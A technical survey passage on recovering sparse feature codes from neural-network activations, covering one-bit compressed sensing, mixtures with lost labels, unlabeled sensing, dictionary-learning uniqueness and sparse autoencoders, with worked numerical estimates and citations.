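To see why, take two codes with 100 ones each that differ in a single feature, and assume for now that the feature directions are perpendicular. The angle between the two activations is about √(2/k), or 0.14 radians. A random probe gives them different signs with probability equal to the angle divided by π, about 4.5%. There are about e¹⁰³⁶ such pairs, and separating all of them takes about 1,036/0.046 ≈ 22,500 random signs. Pairs that differ in more features are further apart and need fewer signs. In general, the count is of order √k × k log(m/k) = k^(3/2) log(m/k). For a per-input guarantee, the decoder has to rule out only the alternatives to one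 code, and the same calculation gives about 1,560 signs, close to the counting bound. Both figures assume an exhaustive search through the supports.

It is unclear whether k^(3/2) is necessary for these codes. Acharya and colleagues listed this as an open problem in 2017, when the counting bound was the best known lower bound.

Tolerating a few mistakes also lowers the number of readings needed. Exact recovery requires every absent feature to have enough tests free of active features. If up to εk false alarms are allowed, only one feature in every group of εk absent features needs enough such tests, because then fewer than εk absent features can survive the vote. *Support Recovery in Universal One-bit Compressed Sensing* (Mazumdar and Pal) uses this idea to get below k² readings for codes with values of both signs. Its method needs order k^(3/2)/√ε · log(m/k) readings and gives no missed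 features and at most εk false alarms. *Improved Support Recovery in Universal One-bit Compressed Sensing* (Matsumoto, Mazumdar and Pal, 2022) improves on this result.

| Uniform guarantee | Sufficient readings, up to a constant | Example with ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact support, any values | k² log m | 138,000 |
| No misses, at most εk false alarms, any values | max(k/ε, k^(3/2)) · log(m/k) | 9,200 |
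| No misses, at most εk false alarms, known range of values | (k/ε) log(m/k) | 4,600 |
| At most εk misses and εk false alarms, any values | (k/ε) log(m/k) | 4,600 |
| Exact support, values 0 or 1 | k^(3/2) log(m/k) | 9,200 |

The figures in the last column are calculated with the unknown constants set to 1, so they are only orders of magnitude. For 0-or-1 codes, the direct estimate above was 22,500. When the codes can take any values, Matsumoto and colleagues also prove that both kinds of tolerance require order k/ε readings, up to logarithmic factors. So a uniform guarantee needs many readings mainly because it requires identifying the last few features.

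A known range of values helps prevent accidental zeros. Matsumoto and colleagues give the features in a test the weights 1, α, α², and so on. The reading is then a polynomial in α whose coefficients are the feature values, and an accidental zero occurs when α is one of its roots. If no active value is more than η times as large as another, every root is at most about 1 + η in size, so a larger α never gives an accidental zero. This works in exact arithmetic, but even with η = 1, a test of 10,000 features would need weights from 1 to about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, and no measurement has that precision.

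### Decoders that do not check every feature

The majority vote checks all m features one by one. *Support Recovery in One-bit Compressed Sensing with Near-Optimal Measurements and Sublinear Time* avoids this by replacing each test with a block of 2 log₂ m tests, one for each binary digit of a feature's number and one for each digit's opposite. If a block contains exactly one active feature, the pattern of nonzero readings gives that feature's number in binary. Accidental zeros can produce the number of an absent feature, so a second set of tests checks each candidate by majority vote.

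Under a uniform guarantee, this takes order k² log(m/k) log m readings, a factor of log m more than the slow decoder needs. The decoding time falls from order mk log m to order k³ log(m/k) log m. In the running example, decoding is only about ten times faster, ignoring constant factors, but the speedup grows almost in proportion to m.

The per-input version sorts the features into a binary tree and tests whole branches. It takes order k log k log m readings, and decoding time is of the same order. The best earlier fast decoder, by Yang, Zhu and Gandikota (2025), needed more than k² log² m. With the constant included, the tree method takes 160 k log₂ k log₂ m readings, or about 2.1 million in the running example. Testing each of the million features separately would take fewer. The tree method needs fewer readings than separate tests only when a much smaller fraction of the features is active.

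### Two laws with the square of k

Dedicated probes need a width of nearly k² for a uniform guarantee, and the number of sign readings needed is also nearly k². In both problems, each feature must be distinguishable from every set of k others. For a dedicated probe, this means that interference from k other features must not cross its threshold. For sign readings, it means that the tests containing those k features must not include all of the tests containing the feature in question.

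Some constructions solve both problems. One assigns each feature a different quadratic modulo 401 and a vector of length 160,801, with entries of 1/√401 for the feature's tests and 0 elsewhere. These are unit vectors, and any two have an inner product of at most 2/401. If 100 features are active with values between −1 and 1, the interference on any dedicated probe is at most 200/401, just under 1/2. A layer of width 160,801 could therefore represent 64 million features with a working dedicated probe for each, whichever 100 are active. The random construction of Garg and colleagues needed 2.6 million dimensions for one million features.

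The analogy is limited because the square of k is a number of dimensions for dedicated probes, each carrying a real number, but a number of bits sent to a joint decoder for sign readings. When all values are known to be 0 or 1, the lower bound of Garg and colleagues for dedicated probes still grows nearly as the square of k, because it rests on Alon's bound on the rank of the response matrix and doesn't require weak features. The requirement for sign readings drops to k^(3/2), since a joint decoder can combine many readings that are each ambiguous.

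### Only some tests are possible on an activation

All these designs require every entry of M to be chosen freely. With a fixed dictionary, each row of M must have the form Aᵀb for some probe b, so the possible rows form only a d-dimensional subspace of the m-dimensional space of all tests.

In the three-colour example, the directions for red, green and blue sum to zero, so any probe's responses to them also sum to zero. A probe that ignores blue must therefore have equal and opposite responses to red and green, which gives an accidental zero when both are active in equal amounts.

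In the running example, an efficient group test would include about 7,000 features, so that roughly half the tests come out positive, and exclude the other 993,000. But if every set of 4,096 feature directions is linearly independent, as random directions are, a probe can be exactly perpendicular to, and so exclude, at most 4,095 features. Baraniuk and colleagues similarly observe that an activation cannot realistically be orthogonal to most of a dictionary's columns when those columns are in general position.

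Approximate tests also fail. The natural probe for a group of g features is the sum of their directions. One active member adds about 1 to the reading, while interference has a standard deviation of about √(gk/d), which is 0.16 for a single feature, 0.49 for a group of ten and 13 for a group of 7,000. Group tests, union-free designs and the fast decoders built on them therefore do not work for a dictionary in heavy superposition.

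The lower bounds carry over because a reading of the activation is also a reading of the code. The counting bound of 1,468 holds for any dictionary, and so does the bound of order k² log m / log k for exact recovery with any values. For exact recovery, the restriction to Aᵀb greatly increases the number of readings needed. By the argument of Acharya and colleagues, a probe can reveal a very weak feature beside 99 strong ones only if it is exactly perpendicular to all 99. A probe that can be perpendicular to only 4,095 features works for about one in 10²³⁷ of the possible sets of 99, so a uniform guarantee would need at least about 10²³⁷ readings. Nonzero thresholds don't help, since the strong features can be strong enough to swamp any threshold. In practice, the unexplained part e would prevent exact zeros anyway. With sign readings, a uniform guarantee for activations therefore makes sense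 only if there is a limit on how unequal the active values can be.

Random probes still work under such a limit because they depend on the angles and distances between activations, not on a choice of subsets. *Sharp estimates on random hyperplane tessellations* (2022) shows that, for an arbitrary set of points and with enough random probes and random thresholds, the fraction of readings on which two points differ matches their distance up to a chosen error. Baraniuk and colleagues prove that on the order of k log(m/k) random signs determine the direction of an activation to within a fixed error ε, if the dictionary covers the space evenly and the activation's inner products with the dictionary are concentrated on few features. Their bound grows as ε⁻⁷, which they do not believe is optimal. Like the similar result for exact readings, this one recovers x but not the code.

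We can recover the support from x only if different supports give clearly different activations. For codes of zeros and ones, the dictionary affects the earlier estimate of 22,500 random signs only through the angles between activations. The smallest of those angles shrink somewhat in a random dictionary of width 4,096, and a rough calculation suggests that the number of signs needed less than doubles.

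Someone with full access to the layer need not use only yes-or-no readings, because they can read the activation directly. An activation of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each contains 65,536 bits, about 45 times the counting bound.

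## What breaks when readings come from different activations and the labels are lost?

All the counts so far assume that every reading comes from the same activation. In the mixture problem described at the start, each query reaches one of ℓ activations at random, and the decoder must find all ℓ supports without knowing which activation produced which reading. Statisticians call this a mixture of linear regressions if the readings are real numbers, and a mixture of linear classifiers if the decoder receives only their signs.

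The problem comes from outside neural networks. Gandikota, Mazumdar and Pal (2020) were motivated by recommendation systems, where a company wants to use anonymous answers to learn what drives each person's preferences. In *Recovery of sparse linear classifiers from mixture of responses*, they tried their algorithms on the film-genre preferences of two users.

### Two codes whose readings fit no sparse code

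In an example with three features and three probes, each probe responds to features 1, 2 and 3 with weights 1, t and t², where t is 2 for the first probe, 3 for the second and 4 for the third. In one code only feature 1 is active, with value 1, so the probes return 1, 1 and 1. In the other code only feature 3 is active, also with value 1, so they return 4, 9 and 16.

Now suppose the first and third probes happen to read the first code and the second probe reads the other. The readings are 1, 9 and 1. A code with one active feature would give readings in the ratio 1:1:1, 2:3:4 or 4:9:16, and none of these fits. The only code that fits is (−63, 48, −8). All three of its features are active, including feature 2, which is active in neither true code.

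Repeating the queries reveals the values each probe can return, but not which values come from the same activation. After a few repeats, the first probe has returned both 1 and 4, and the second both 1 and 9. The decoder still has to determine whether the first probe's 4 belongs with the second probe's 1 or its 9. With two codes and p probes, there are 2ᵖ⁻¹ ways to match the readings.

### Real-valued readings

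With real numbers, the values can replace the missing labels. In the example, the second code's reading is larger for every t above 1, so sorting each probe's readings puts 1, 1, 1 in one list and 4, 9, 16 in the other. An ordinary decoder can then handle each list separately.

Krishnamurthy, Mazumdar and colleagues (2019), in *Sample Complexity of Learning Mixtures of Sparse Linear Regressions*, turn this into a general method. They use the same kind of probe, with weights 1, t, t², t³ and so on, so the reading of each code is a polynomial in t with at most k terms. The difference between two such polynomials has at most 2k terms, and by Descartes' rule of signs it has at most 2k positive roots. The ranking of two codes can change only at one of these roots. For ℓ codes there are fewer than kℓ² roots in total, so a short interval chosen at random will probably contain none. If all 2k probes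 take their t from that interval, the ranking stays the same throughout. Each probe needs about ℓ ln(ℓk²) repeats for every code to turn up, which makes

2kℓ ln(ℓk²)

readings in all. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also prove that at least 2kℓ are necessary. For two activations with k = 100, the method takes about 3,960 readings, and the minimum is 400.

These probes require exact arithmetic. With a million features and t = 1/2, the weight on a feature halfway down the list is below 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰.

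Mazumdar and Pal (2020), in *Recovery of Sparse Signals from a Mixture of Linear Samples*, give a more practical method for two codes, with random Gaussian probes and noisy readings. They repeat each probe until they can estimate its two underlying values. To match the values of two probes, they also query the sum of the probes, and the difference as a cross-check. In the example, the first probe returns 1 or 4 and the second returns 1 or 9. The sum probe returns 2 or 13 if the two 1s belong to the same code, and 5 or 10 if they do not. Once the readings are sorted by code, ordinary compressed sensing recovers each code. Without noise, the total number of readings is of order k log m log k. With noise, the number of repeats grows as the two codes get closer together, unless one accepts an error as large as the distance between them, in which case one code is a good enough answer for both.

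This method also works for activations in superposition, because the sum of two probes is itself a probe. In the running example, basis pursuit needs about 1,325 random probes for each code. If readings are exact, it takes three readings of a probe on average to see both codes' values, and one reading of its sum with the first probe to match those values to the first probe's. Recovering both codes therefore takes about 5,300 readings, compared with 2,650 if the labels were known.

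Sometimes probes can't be repeated, for instance when each reading uses a new random probe. Arpino and Venkataramanan (2023), in *Statistical-Computational Tradeoffs in Mixed Sparse Linear Regression*, study this case for two codes. Outside a narrow symmetric regime, a simple thresholding algorithm identifies the relevant features from about as many readings as ordinary sparse regression needs. This works because multiplying each reading by its probe's response to a feature, then averaging over many random probes, gives the feature's mean value in the two codes.

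If the second code is the exact negative of the first, that mean is zero for every feature. The signs of the readings are then random, so only their sizes are informative. Peng and Tsakiris (2020), in *Homomorphic Sensing of Subspace Arrangements*, note that this is the same problem as phase retrieval. They also note that 2k generic readings (200 in the running example) still determine the code up to its overall sign. But Arpino and Venkataramanan give evidence that fast algorithms need on the order of k² readings in this symmetric case, or about 10,000.

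### Sign readings and counting

Signs are much harder to match up. Gandikota and colleagues explain that, with two codes, a probe that gets the same sign from both doesn't help separate them. If two probes each get one plus and one minus, we can't tell whether the two pluses came from the same code, and there are no magnitudes to sort by.

The number of codes that contain a feature, or at least one of two features, can be estimated without knowing which code produced which sign. *Efficient Support Recovery of Mixtures of Sparse Linear Classifiers with Fewer Measurements* (Li and Mazumdar, 2026) uses these counts to work around the lost labels.

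1. Repeat every query and its negative. By convention a reading of zero has a plus sign, so a code that contains none of the queried features returns a plus to both. A code with a nonzero reading returns a minus to exactly one of them. The share of minus signs therefore shows how many codes respond.
2. Find the union of the supports. Together the codes have at most kℓ active features, so one can treat them as a single code and apply the group tests and fast decoders for one-bit readings. A group tests negative only if no repeat ever returns a minus.
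3. Query each feature in the union by itself, and pick out those that belong to exactly one code.
4. Query these features in pairs. If both features belong to the same code, at most one code responds. Otherwise two codes do.
5. Pair each shared feature with one feature that is unique to each code. Suppose the shared feature occurs in F codes. If one of them also contains the unique feature, at most F codes respond to the pair, and otherwise F + 1 do.

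Seeing every code at least once takes on the order of ℓ log ℓ repeats per query, but counting takes on the order of ℓ². Counting takes more repeats because counts that differ by one correspond to frequencies that differ by 1/ℓ, and the error in an estimated frequency shrinks only as the inverse square root of the number of repeats.

Here is an example with eight features and two codes. The first code has support {1, 3, 4}, with values 2, −1 and 1. The second has support {2, 4, 5}, with values 1, −3 and 2. The group tests eliminate features 6, 7 and 8. We then send each of the following queries 100 times and its negative 100 times.

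| Features in the query | Expected minus signs in 200 answers | Codes that respond |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 or 5 alone | 50 | 1 |
| 4 alone | 100 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 50 | 1 |
| 2 and 5 | 50 | 1 |
| 1 and 2, 1 and 5, 2 and 3, or 3 and 5 | 100 | 2 |
| 1 and 4, or 2 and 4 | 100 | 2 |

Features 1, 2, 3 and 5 each belong to one code. Features 1 and 3 share a code, and so do features 2 and 5. Feature 4 occurs in two codes, and adding feature 1 or feature 2 to the query does not raise the count to three, so feature 4 shares a code with each of them. The supports are {1, 3, 4} and {2, 4, 5}. Li and Mazumdar's formula implies that repeating each query and its negative 77 times would make every count correct with 99% probability.

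Cancellation does no harm here. If feature 3 had the value −2, it would cancel feature 1, and the query for the pair would return no minus signs. But features in different codes can't cancel each other, so a count below the cut-off of 75 still means that the two features share a code.

### Codes without a feature of their own

Steps 4 and 5 assume that every code has at least one active feature that no other code has. Gandikota and colleagues rely on this condition in their 2020 paper, as earlier work on matrix factorization had done, and Li and Mazumdar keep it. Without it, counts of single features and pairs may not be enough. Compare two collections of four supports:

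- {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} and the empty set
- {1, 2, 3}, {1}, {2} and {3}

In both collections, each feature occurs in two codes and each pair of features occurs together in one, so only a query about all three features can distinguish the collections. Three codes respond to that query in the first collection and four in the second.

Gandikota and colleagues regard the condition as mild, which is true for unrelated tokens with rare features. If all million features in the running example were equally common, two tokens would share only 0.01 active features on average. The condition is harder to meet when features are common. Suppose there are 50 tokens, and each active feature of one token occurs independently on a tenth of all tokens. That token has only about a 44% chance of having an active feature that none of the other 49 has.

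In 2021, Gandikota and colleagues removed the condition by counting longer patterns, which specify whether each of several features is present or absent. Among ℓ different supports, at least one feature is present in some and absent from others. Either its presence or its absence applies to at most half of the supports. Adding that to the pattern and repeating the step on the supports that still fit produces a pattern of at most log₂ ℓ features that fits only one support.

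The decoder can then complete that support by adding each remaining feature to the pattern in turn, keeping the feature if the count stays at one and removing it if the count drops to zero. It subtracts the finished support from all the counts and repeats the process for the other ℓ − 1 supports. In both of the collections above, only one code contains features 1 and 2. Adding feature 3 to the pattern gives a count of zero in the first collection and one in the second, so the support is {1, 2} in the first and {1, 2, 3} in the second.

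Their other method uses only counts of feature triples. It puts the number of codes that contain features i, j and h in position (i, j, h) of a three-dimensional array, or tensor. Each code contributes an array with a 1 wherever all three features are in its support and a 0 elsewhere, so the tensor is the sum of ℓ such arrays. If the supports are linearly independent when written as vectors of zeros and ones, there is only one way to split the tensor into such arrays, and Jennrich's algorithm, a standard procedure, finds it.

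Each example collection has four supports but only three features, so its supports are not independent. Gandikota and colleagues therefore let the decoder swap present and absent for some features before splitting the tensor. Adding a fourth feature that no code contains, and swapping it, makes the supports in both collections independent. The features to swap are not known in advance, so the decoder may have to try up to about 2^(kℓ) choices.

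Polyanskii's method in *On learning sparse vectors from mixture of responses* does not need the condition either. It counts how many supports overlap with a chosen set of features, using random positive weights to avoid cancellation. He proves that if two collections of supports differ, some set of at most min(k, ℓ) features gives different counts for them. In the example, all three features are needed.

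### Counts of sign queries

Each count below is sufficient for its method, but none is known to be necessary. The last two columns give order-of-magnitude estimates for the running example, with every unknown constant set to 1 and λ = 100, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 2% in Li and Mazumdar's two-round scheme.

| Scheme | Condition on the supports | Sufficient queries, up to a constant | ℓ = 2 | ℓ = 50 |
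|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandikota and colleagues, 2020 | each has its own feature | ℓ⁶k³ log² m | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁸ |
| Gandikota and colleagues, 2021, patterns | none | ℓ³(ℓk)^(log₂ ℓ + 2) · log(ℓkm) log m | 10¹⁰ | 10³⁶ |
| Gandikota and colleagues, 2021, tensor of triples | independent after swaps | ℓ³(ℓk)⁴ · log(ℓkm) log m | 10¹² | 10²² |
| Polyanskii | none | kℓ³ · max(2eℓ, 2ek)^min(ℓ, k) · log² m | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁴⁶ |
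| Li and Mazumdar, queries fixed in advance | each has its own feature | k³ℓ⁵ log² m · log(kℓλ log m) | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁸ |
| Li and Mazumdar, two rounds | each has its own feature | k²ℓ⁴ log² m · log(kℓλ log m) | 10⁹ | 10¹⁴ |
| Li and Mazumdar, several rounds | each has its own feature | kℓ⁴ log(kℓλ) log m · log(kℓλ log m) | 10⁶ | 10¹² |

The 2021 pattern bound is called quasi-polynomial because its exponent contains log ℓ. The bound grows faster than any fixed power of ℓ but more slowly than an exponential.

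The factor k³ arises because all the queries are fixed in advance. For every pair of features, the design must include a query that contains both and leaves out all the other active features, of which there may be almost kℓ. If each query includes each feature with probability 1/(kℓ), about one query in e(kℓ)² meets this condition for a given pair and a given set of other active features. Covering all the possible sets multiplies the number of queries by a further factor of about kℓ log m.

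A two-round decoder first finds the union, then queries pairs directly. With two codes and k = 100, there are 200 single features and 19,900 pairs. Li and Mazumdar's formula gives 133 repeats of each query and its negative, so the second round takes about 5.3 million queries. More rounds let the decoder skip most of the pairs. For example, it can compare one unique feature with all the others, set aside those that belong to the same code, and repeat with what remains, which would take ℓ rounds. Li and Mazumdar use a clustering method that needs only about log log(kℓ) rounds, plus three for the other steps.

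For two codes, most of these schemes do no better than querying each of the million features separately, with enough repeats to count correctly. That takes about 320 million queries, plus the 5.3 million pair queries. Only the scheme with several rounds needs clearly fewer. The others become worthwhile when active features are much rarer.

The known lower bounds are far smaller. Polyanskii gives one of order kℓ log m / log(ℓ + 1). The counting bound for yes-or-no readings is stronger here, and it still holds when the code behind each reading is chosen at random. It gives about 2,940 queries for two codes and 73,200 for fifty. This bound grows roughly in proportion to ℓ, while the best sufficient count grows with ℓ⁴. Li and Mazumdar leave open how much of that gap can be closed.

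### Where labels get lost in a network

A stored activation never raises this problem, because all 4,096 of its numbers are available together and one can apply any number of probes to them later. Someone working with a network could still end up with a mixture in two ways.

In the first case, each run of the model yields one reading, and the input varies between runs. If the same few inputs recur, the methods above apply. Mazumdar and Pal's method is the most useful for two inputs because it needs only random probes and their sums.

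The second is a log that drops the token identities. If each entry holds all the readings of one token, shuffling the entries does no harm, since the decoder can work on each entry separately. If the log mixes individual readings from different tokens, the theory helps only when there are many readings of each activation. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' minimum of 2kℓ is 200 readings per activation in the running example. A log with one reading from each of 100,000 tokens falls short by a factor of 200, and no way of matching up the readings can make up for the missing ones. The methods also assume that ℓ is known, which is seldom true of a log.

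The sign-counting method has further trouble with superposition. It queries one or two features and needs zero response to the rest, but a probe of an activation can have zero response to at most 4,095 of the million features. This rules out the group tests that find the union. The later steps would be possible if the union were known from another source. Two codes have a union of at most 200 features, and a probe in 4,096 dimensions can respond to one of them and be perpendicular to the other 199 if their directions are linearly independent. This no longer works in general once kℓ exceeds 4,096, which happens at 41 activations.

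The unexplained part e is a problem even then. The method needs a reading of exactly zero from any code that lacks the queried feature. With e in the activation, the reading is slightly positive or negative, so either the query or its negative returns a minus, just as if the code contained the feature. Every count then equals ℓ. Comparing each reading with a threshold above the typical size of b·e fixes this, as long as the active values are well above the threshold.

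### Averages over tokens

People often average activations over the tokens of a text. This loses the labels in a different way. The average of 50 activations is

x̄ = Az̄ + ē,

where z̄ is the average of the 50 codes and ē the average of the errors. There is no random choice between codes here, and every probe reads the same vector x̄. It is therefore an ordinary recovery problem, but with a much less sparse code. If each token has 100 active features and no two tokens share any, z̄ has 5,000 active features, and k ln(m/k) rises from 921 to about 26,500.

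The layer has only 4,096 numbers to read, so any 4,096 linearly independent feature directions can reproduce x̄ exactly. Some wrong codes therefore reproduce x̄ with fewer active features than the true code, and searching for the sparsest code would give a wrong answer even with unlimited computing time.

The average has fewer active features when tokens share some, but they have to share nearly all of them for basis pursuit to work. If s of each token's 100 active features are shared by all 50 tokens and the other 100 − s are unique to that token, the average has s + 50(100 − s) active features. Basis pursuit can recover about 370 with a random dictionary of this size, so s must be at least 95.

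Averaged readings are much better for detecting whether one particular feature is active throughout the text. A dedicated probe for a feature with value 1 on every token still returns 1 on average. If the other active features vary independently from token to token, their interference mostly averages out, and its standard deviation falls from 0.156 to 0.022. But a feature with value 1 on only one of the 50 tokens averages 0.02, which is less than the standard deviation of the remaining interference, so averages are nearly useless for listing every feature that was active.

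### Readings whose order is lost

Labels can also go missing within a single activation, when we have all the readings but don't know which probe gave which. Twice as many random readings as unknowns are enough to recover any vector even without the labels. *Unlabeled Sensing with Random Linear Measurements* gives a small example where fewer readings fail. Take a vector with two unknown numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the three readings x₁, x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂. The vector (1, −3) gives 1, −3 and −5. The vector (−5, 1) gives −5, 1 and −3, the same three numbers in another order. A fourth reading, x₁ − x₂, distinguishes the two vectors because it is 4 for the first and −6 for the second.

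The factor of two is necessary as well as sufficient for random probes. With fewer readings, there are always two different vectors that give the same unordered list. The readings may also come from a longer list of known probes, with no record of which were used.

Losing the labels matters much less when the code is sparse. Peng and Tsakiris prove that 2k unordered readings determine every code with k active features if the matrix M is generic. Ordered readings require the same number, so the running example still needs only 200. Roughly, the possible readings for one support in one order form a k-dimensional subspace, and with 2k readings, two such subspaces in general position meet only at zero. The theorem does not directly cover a trained dictionary, because M = PA is then not fully generic.

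*Toeplitz Unlabeled Sensing* (Hong and Tsakiris, 2025) restates the requirement that the probes be sufficiently generic, and shows a case where two different vectors fit the same reordered readings. Reading individual neurons violates this requirement. If we read each of the 4,096 neurons twice, we get 8,192 numbers, but every value appears twice and we can't tell which neuron it came from. One remedy in the 2015 paper is to read the first neuron once, the second twice, the third three times and so on. If all the neurons have different values, the number of copies of a value identifies its neuron, but this takes about 8.4 million readings.

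The general method in the 2015 paper finds the answer by trying every possible order of the readings, which is impractical because even 200 readings have about 10³⁷⁵ orders. The guarantee against noise is also weak. For any given vector, the error goes to zero as the noise does, but how small the noise must be to keep the error low may depend on the vector.

The readings are usually in the same order for every token, as when someone exports a table of them without its column names. Anyone who can run the model can then feed it one known input, compute what each probe should return, and match the columns by value.

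## What breaks when the feature directions have to be learned?

Nearly every probe count so far assumes that the decoder knows the dictionary A. Nobody knows the dictionary of a trained network, so an interpreter must estimate the feature directions from many activations, along with the sparse code of each activation. This can fail because the activations don't determine the dictionary, or because the training method doesn't find it even when they do. Extra probes help with neither problem, since a wrong direction affects every activation that contains the feature.

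### When sparse activations determine the dictionary

Feature directions can be learned only up to order and scale, because reordering the features doesn't change the activations, and neither does doubling a direction and halving its feature's values. Neither ambiguity matters for finding supports. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) assume exact activations with at most k active features each, and a dictionary that never gives two different codes this sparse the same activation. They prove that, given enough varied activations, any method that reproduces them with codes this sparse has found the true dictionary, up to order and scale.

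The argument is geometric.

1. Activations with the same k active features lie in the k-dimensional space spanned by those features' directions, and k of them in general position determine that space.
2. Suppose another dictionary B also explains every activation with k columns. If enough activations share one support, then by the pigeonhole principle at least k of them use the same k columns of B. Those columns must span the same space.
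3. Two supports with exactly one feature in common give two spaces that meet only along that feature's direction. A combinatorial lemma shows that B must have a column along each such line.

To picture the last step, suppose red, green and blue have independent directions in three-dimensional space. Tokens with red and green lie in one plane, tokens with red and blue lie in another, and the planes meet along red's direction. But if red never occurs without green, tokens with red lie in only one plane. Replacing red's direction with the sum of the red and green directions, and subtracting red's value from green's, then explains the data equally well.

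Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, turn this into a condition on the data. For each feature, the supports that contain it should have no other feature in common. In the running example, 20,000 of the 10⁴⁴² supports are enough to meet this condition. The million features can be arranged in 100 grids of 100 by 100, with every row and every column as a support. Each feature is then in one row and one column, which share no other feature.

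Some features of language probably violate the condition. If a network has one feature for French text and another for text in any Romance language, the French feature never occurs without the Romance one. Sparsity alone then can't determine whether the French direction includes some of the Romance direction.

If supports and values are random, Hillar and Sommer's theorem uses about (k + 1) activations for every possible support, or 10⁴⁴⁴ in the running example. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem uses far fewer distinct supports but more activations in each, because its pigeonhole step has to allow for every set of k columns that B might use. These counts are sufficient but not necessary. For 100 features with 10 active, the first formula gives 2 × 10¹⁴, whereas an experiment described below needed about 1,000. The theorems are therefore useful for judging how varied the data should be, but give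 almost no help in planning how much to collect.

Garfinkle and Hillar also allow for noise and for a wrong guess at the number of features, m, which an interpreter doesn't know. If a dictionary reproduces every activation to within a small enough error ε, using k columns each time, its columns are within a constant times ε of the true directions. A dictionary with fewer than m columns can't fit the data that well. One with more than m may contain only some of the true directions. With the grid supports above, a dictionary with 100,000 surplus columns still gets at least 900,000 of the million directions right, but the guarantee disappears once there are twice as many columns as features.

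### Readings that give the codes but not the directions

If the same p probes read every activation, with p below d, the data are y = PAz and the uniqueness theorem applies to PA. The data can then determine the codes and PA, but not A itself, because some directions in activation space produce no response in any probe. In the running example, 1,325 readings leave 2,771 of the 4,096 dimensions of each feature direction undetermined.

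Hillar and Sommer illustrate this with image patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They compressed each patch to half its size with a random matrix, then used sparse coding to learn a dictionary from the compressed patches. The learned directions looked like noise, but the inferred codes were right. Correlating these codes with the original patches recovered the familiar edge-like patterns that sparse coding finds in uncompressed images.

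So PA is enough to find the active features. The full directions matter for adding a feature to an activation or tracing its effect on later layers. They also matter in blind compressed sensing, where the goal is to rebuild x itself. Gleichman and Eldar tried three restrictions on the unknown basis, and in simulations with sufficiently sparse signals, their methods did about as well as standard methods that are given the basis. *New Guarantees for Blind Compressed Sensing* (Aghagolzadeh and Radha, 2015) drops those restrictions and allows more directions than dimensions. It combines the uniqueness theory with results on recovering low-rank matrices, which apply because activations with a shared support span at most k dimensions.

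### How a sparse autoencoder estimates directions and codes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes

ẑ = σ(Wx + c) and x̂ = Dẑ + b.

The first formula is the encoder. Each row of W is a probe for one learned feature, or latent, and σ is a simple nonlinearity such as the ReLU. The second formula is the decoder, whose matrix D has the learned directions as its columns. Training adjusts all the weights to make ‖x − x̂‖² small while keeping the codes sparse. Sparsity can come from a penalty on the sum of |ẑ_j| or, in a Top-K SAE, from keeping only the k largest values. A JumpReLU SAE instead sets every value below a threshold to zero.

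Classical sparse coding alternates between solving the Lasso separately for each activation with the dictionary fixed and improving the dictionary with the codes fixed. An SAE replaces the first step with an encoder, which computes the codes in a single pass through fixed weights. Statisticians call this amortised inference because most of the computation happens once, during training, and they call the resulting loss of accuracy the amortisation gap.

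*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that the gap can't be zero when m exceeds d and two or more features can be active. The argument for nonnegative values and an encoder without biases uses the fact that the ReLU's inputs are Cz, where z is the code and C = WA is an m × m matrix of rank at most d.

1. If feature j alone is active, latent j must return its value, so C_jj = 1. Every other latent i must return zero. The ReLU removes negative numbers, so this only requires C_ij ≤ 0.
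2. If i and j are both active, latent i must return z_i, but it receives z_i + C_ij z_j. So C_ij must be 0.
3. The same holds for every pair, so C is the identity matrix. Its rank is m, which is larger than d.

With three colours at 120 degrees, an encoder that uses the colours' own directions is exact if only one colour is active at a time, because the two absent colours receive negative numbers. It can make errors when two colours are active. In the earlier example with red at 1 and green at 0.3, it underestimates red at 0.85 and misses green.

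The theorem rules out only an encoder that recovers exact values for every sparse code, so it allows one with errors of one part in a million. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't conflict with earlier results in which one-pass encoders succeed approximately, or with high probability on random codes. The earlier estimates for the running example, about 32 active features for thresholding and 370 for basis pursuit, give a better idea of the size of the loss.

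O'Neill and colleagues also measured the gap, using 16 features in 8 dimensions with 3 active. They matched each learned feature to a true one and averaged the absolute correlations between them, so 1 means perfect recovery. When the true dictionary was given, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE's encoder, and optimising the code of each activation separately scored highest. When both the dictionary and the codes had to be learned, sparse coding recovered the codes more than 10% better than the other methods. Sparse coding and the encoder with a hidden layer also both learned directions about 10% better than the SAE did.

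O'Neill and colleagues got different results on a language model. They trained three methods on GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional activations for 406 million tokens, using 16,896 latents. One language model then wrote a short description of each latent, and another used the description to predict where the latent would be active. The median score was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for both the SAE and sparse coding. The researchers attribute sparse coding's low score to poor training. These scores are weak evidence about which method finds the right codes, because a latent can be easy to describe without matching a feature that the network uses.

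### Combinations that training never contained

A dictionary should be most useful when familiar features occur in a new combination. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tests this.

Their smallest example has three features in two dimensions, like the colours. The training data contain red with green and green with blue, but never red with blue, and the task is to detect red above 1/2. With the feature directions 120 degrees apart, one linear probe returns the amount of red minus the amount of blue, whatever the amount of green. It makes no mistakes on the training data, where red and blue never occur together. On new tokens that contain both red and blue, with each amount spread evenly between 0 and 1, it misses three quarters of the cases where red is above 1/2.

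More encoder capacity did not solve this. Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a hidden layer of 256 units to an SAE's encoder. The SAE then recovered the codes of pairs seen in training almost perfectly, but it assigned every activation with the new pair to one of those earlier pairs. Sparse coding recovered all three features, up to scale, because it solves for each activation's code using the dictionary and doesn't depend on which pairs appeared in training.

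The larger experiments use random feature directions, usually with 10 active features whose values lie between 0 and 1. In training, the first feature occurs only with features from the first half of the list. In the test, it occurs only with features from the second half. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare four approaches:

- FISTA, a fast solver for the Lasso, with the true dictionary
- FISTA with a dictionary learned by the classical alternating method
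- SAEs, in ReLU, JumpReLU, Top-K and matching-pursuit versions
- a linear probe on the raw activations

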